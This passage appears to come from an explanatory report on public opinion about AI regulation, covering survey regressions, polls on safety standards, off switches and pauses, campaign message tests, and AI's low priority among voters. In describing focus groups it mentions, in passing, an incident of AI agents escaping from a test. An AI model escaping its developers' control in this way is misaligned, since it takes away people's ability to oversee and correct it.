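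Respondents also said whether AI was an opportunity or a risk for society, again on a seven-point scale. Lundgren and Tallberg then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each characteristic was associated with support for regulation, holding the others equal. The table gives some of the differences.

| People compared | Difference in support (points on the 1–7 scale) |
|---|---|
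| See AI as a risk, rather than an opportunity | +0.63 |
| Chose the midpoint on risk, rather than opportunity | −0.21 |
| High education, rather than low | +0.66 |
| High income, rather than low | +0.62 |
| Know a lot about AI, rather than less | +0.26 |
| High trust in technology firms, rather than low | +0.13 |
| High trust in government, rather than low | +0.12 |
| Left-wing, rather than centrist | +0.09 |
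| Right-wing, rather than centrist | −0.04 |

People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than otherwise similar people who saw it as an opportunity. This is a moderate difference, about 0.4 standard deviations. It is about two and a half times the difference for knowledge and five times the difference for trust in technology firms. Chance could easily explain the results for trust and ideology.

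Perceived risk mattered no more than education or income. For a British man under 35 who is outside the workforce and has little education and a low income, the model predicts a score for regulation support of about 4.4 if he sees AI as an opportunity and about 5.0 if he sees it as a risk. A man who is just as optimistic but has a high level of education and a high income would score about 5.7. So a good deal of support for regulation comes from people who aren't particularly worried.

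The negative figure for people at the midpoint is odd, because they supported regulation less than both the optimists and the worried. If support simply rose with worry, they would fall between the two groups. One likely reason for their low support is that people who had no strong views, or who barely read the questions, chose 4 for everything, and 4 is well below the average level of support. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, though it was rather demanding.

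The full model explains only about 15% of the variation in support, and it can't show that worry comes before support. Someone who already thinks companies need restraining might call AI a risk for that reason.

### Are the present rules enough?

Worry might also affect support indirectly, by changing what people think of existing rules. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli looked for such indirect effects in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), using a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that help predict one another.

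Suppose clouds make rain more likely, and rain makes people open their umbrellas. Once we know whether it is raining, knowing whether it is cloudy doesn't help us predict whether people have their umbrellas open. The network would therefore have one arrow from clouds to rain and another from rain to umbrellas, but none from clouds to umbrellas.

In the German network, an arrow runs from the fear that AI will become uncontrollable to people's opinion of the European Union's planned AI rules, and another runs from that opinion to support for legal requirements on AI. No arrow runs directly from fear to support. The first two columns of figures below show what the most and least fearful people thought of the EU's rules, and the last shows how many people with each opinion wanted legal requirements.

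| Opinion of the EU's rules | Strongly fear uncontrollable AI | Strongly reject that fear | Want legal requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 47.8% | 16.5% | 93.4% |
| Appropriate | 35.3% | 54.6% | 92.2% |
| Too strict | 8.8% | 19.6% | 72.9% |
| Don't know | 8.2% | 9.3% | 87.6% |

Fear made a large difference to what people thought of the rules, but very little to whether they wanted rules at all. We estimate, by weighting the reported figures, that about 91% of the most fearful people wanted legal requirements, compared with 88% of the least fearful. Support was already 90% overall, so fear could not have raised it much.

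Cremaschi and colleagues report that opinions of the EU's rules explain 32.9% of the variance in support, and that fear of losing control explains 87.7% of the variance in those opinions. But the published probabilities imply that opinions of the EU's rules account for only 4% to 5% of the variation in people's yes-or-no answers about legal requirements. The reported figures therefore can't describe variation in those answers, and probably describe variation in the probabilities the network predicts.

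The arrows don't establish causes either. The researchers ruled out some directions in advance, such as fear of AI affecting a person's age, and the software inferred the rest from correlations. People may fear AI partly because they think the rules are weak. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's plans before the interview, so most respondents probably formed their opinion of them during the call.

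### One remedy for several worries

People who worry about AI for different reasons should want different policies, because a policy that addresses one worry may do nothing about another. A driver afraid of losing his job might want retraining or a tax on automation. Someone afraid of misuse might want AI companies to check who their customers are, and someone afraid of losing control of AI might want tests before release, a reliable off switch or a slowdown in AI development.

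In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Many supporters must have had reasons other than concern about human survival. Since 25% of Americans were not concerned about AI threatening human survival, at least 11% of the public, or 44% of the unconcerned, must still have supported the standards.

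The coalition is probably broad because "safety standards" is a vague term. A parent can take it to mean protecting children from chatbots, while an engineer takes it to mean limiting what an AI agent can do unsupervised. They would start to disagree when someone had to write a specific standard.

More specific policies can also be popular with people whose main worry they don't address. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch mainly guards against loss of control, but most Americans worry more about misuse. Perhaps most people see no reason to refuse a safeguard that seems to have no downside, whether or not it guards against what worries them most.

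People agree much less about who should write the rules. Gallup found that 97% of Americans wanted AI safety to be subject to rules, but only 54% wanted the government to create them, about as many as wanted companies to work out a shared set (53%). In the seven-country survey, perceived risk was related to how much people wanted regulation to put safety first, but much less to whether they preferred governments or companies to regulate, or national or international rules.

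### When safety has a price

The Quinnipiac question mentions a drawback, slower development, but many people would count that as a benefit. When asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

Falling behind China is a more serious drawback, but most voters still chose caution when a pollster mentioned it. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" is an appealing word, and the pollster didn't tell voters how far ahead China would get or what would follow.

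Support seems to fall as the proposed restriction becomes more severe. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on dangers from AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe. CBS News summarised its September 2026 poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

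In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two proposals that differ in several randomly chosen features, so they often have to give up one feature they like to get another. Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg gave each respondent nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, made either the government or technology firms the regulator, and set either national or international rules.

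Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, the safety proposal won roughly 60% of the time.

A 60–40 split is a clear preference, but a much weaker one than 86–9. Part of the difference must come from the countries, since the preference for safety was weaker in India than in the United States, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. Careless answers would also have pulled the result towards 50%. Even so, people who support both safety and innovation can approve of every safety rule in a poll and then divide when they have to choose between the two, and average ratings of innovation-oriented proposals were above the midpoint too.

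Highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than people with none of these advantages. Since education and income were associated with *more* support for regulation in general, some of that support must be for rules with purposes other than safety.

The experiment didn't include any drawback that respondents would bear themselves. A stricter test would randomly vary the drawbacks of a safety rule, such as a higher monthly bill for AI services or a year's delay to a useful medicine, and measure how large they had to be before support fell below half.

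Arguments against regulation might also reduce support, but there is little evidence on how much. The optimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment lowered support for intervention only slightly, but a real campaign would repeat its arguments for months, name the people who support them and attack a particular bill.

### Which dangers should campaigners talk about?

People who want stricter rules disagree about whether to lead with extinction or with harms closer to everyday life. Trippenbach and colleagues favour the second approach. In their 2025 test of messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise respondents, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

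They offer three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they may dismiss a message that everyone will die. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress hard to believe. Finally, they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. An AI takeover is harder for parents to imagine than a chatbot harming their child, because nobody has lived through one.

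Trippenbach and colleagues also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite years of public warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to AI. This fits their argument, but people search for what is in the news, and someone frightened by a warning about extinction might search for a different phrase.

They consider a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which raised public concern about nuclear war. They answer that nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and that many viewers remembered the Second World War. If so, the barrier is the lack of a real example, and warnings about extinction may work once people have one.

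Focus groups from summer 2026 give this idea some support. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of research by a consultancy, in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a message.

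The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the consultancy replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's escaped agents. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect".

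The size of the effect can't be estimated, because Engagious gives no scores or participant numbers and nobody randomly assigned people to the two scripts. The August script also differed in other ways. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. Participants found the opposing "techno-optimistic" script weak, but the industry's campaigners might have written a stronger one.

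Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed measures, including government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. In the larger surveys, too, many people who weren't worried wanted rules.

If safety rules are popular without any talk of extinction, campaigners may have little reason to mention it. But the worries they raise could influence which rules legislators write. A campaign about children might produce age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about an AI agent that escapes from a test. Trippenbach and colleagues expect mobilisation around everyday harms to create demand for broader measures too, but a message test can't confirm that political prediction.

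The best approach probably depends on the policy. Independent testing can catch several kinds of danger, so a campaign for it can start with jobs or children without losing much. A pause on the most advanced systems is hard to justify by pointing to homework and deepfakes, so its supporters will eventually have to explain the catastrophe they want to prevent. They needn't fear that this will distract people from present harms, since Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that it does. Engagious recommends starting with present harms, moving to the escaped agents and ending with future catastrophe, but it hasn't tested this order against another using the same material.

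### Low on the list

People can support a policy for years without giving it much thought. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). The economy came first, with 29% of answers, followed by government ethics and reform at 9% and immigration at 7%. Fewer than 4% of voters named AI.

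A direct question gives a very different impression. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The table also includes Jain's survey of voters' top issues and Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff.

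| Question | Result for AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is it important that candidates have a clear AI plan? | 81% of voters said yes | Harbath |
| What are your top two issues? | 6% of voters named AI | Jain |
| Which one issue should candidates talk about? (own words) | Under 4% of voters named AI | Daniller and colleagues |
| Which three issues will matter most to voters? | 6% of staff chose AI or data centres | Punchbowl News |

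A voter can call an AI plan important without ranking it above anything else, and might well say the same about plans for water, roads and schools. The other questions make voters weigh AI against other issues, but they may understate its importance, because a truck driver who fears automation could answer "jobs" or "the economy" and never mention AI.

The salience of AI may be rising from this low level. Gizmodo reported a poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other over the previous year, though an issue that starts near the bottom has plenty of room to rise. Other issues still dominated the midterm elections on November 3. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for everything else.

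Alarming messages can change people's opinions without making them act. The pessimistic statement used by Battiston and colleagues made people more likely to support intervention but not clearly more willing to sign a petition, even though signing takes less effort than attending a meeting or voting for a different party.

### Have legislators noticed?

Congressional staff seem to know that AI decides few votes. In the Punchbowl News survey, 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be among voters' top three issues, while 6% chose AI or data centres (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff). A legislator who hears this from advisers has little electoral reason to risk a fight with AI companies, even if 86% of the public would approve.

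Trippenbach and colleagues cite political research which found that officials and organised interests have more influence over policy than popular opinion does when the public cares little about an issue. American AI policy fits this account. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the least popular combination in their experiment was national regulation by technology firms to promote innovation, which they consider close to the US government's current approach.

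Two attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws failed, which might be evidence that public opinion matters. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a poll in which 81% of likely voters said that Congress should not stop states from protecting children's safety and privacy online. But public opinion may not have caused the failures, since state governments had their own reasons to defend their powers and some Republicans disliked AI companies anyway.

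Neither party has yet persuaded most people that it has the right policy on AI. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI, the highest figure for any of the 12 issues in the survey. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. Some of the 51% may not know what the parties propose. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, thinks either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach.

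AI could decide a close election without becoming everyone's main concern. In a district where one candidate leads by two points, the race becomes a tie if one voter in a hundred switches sides. Jain's 6% would be more than enough if some of them were willing to leave their usual party over AI and the candidates offered different AI policies.
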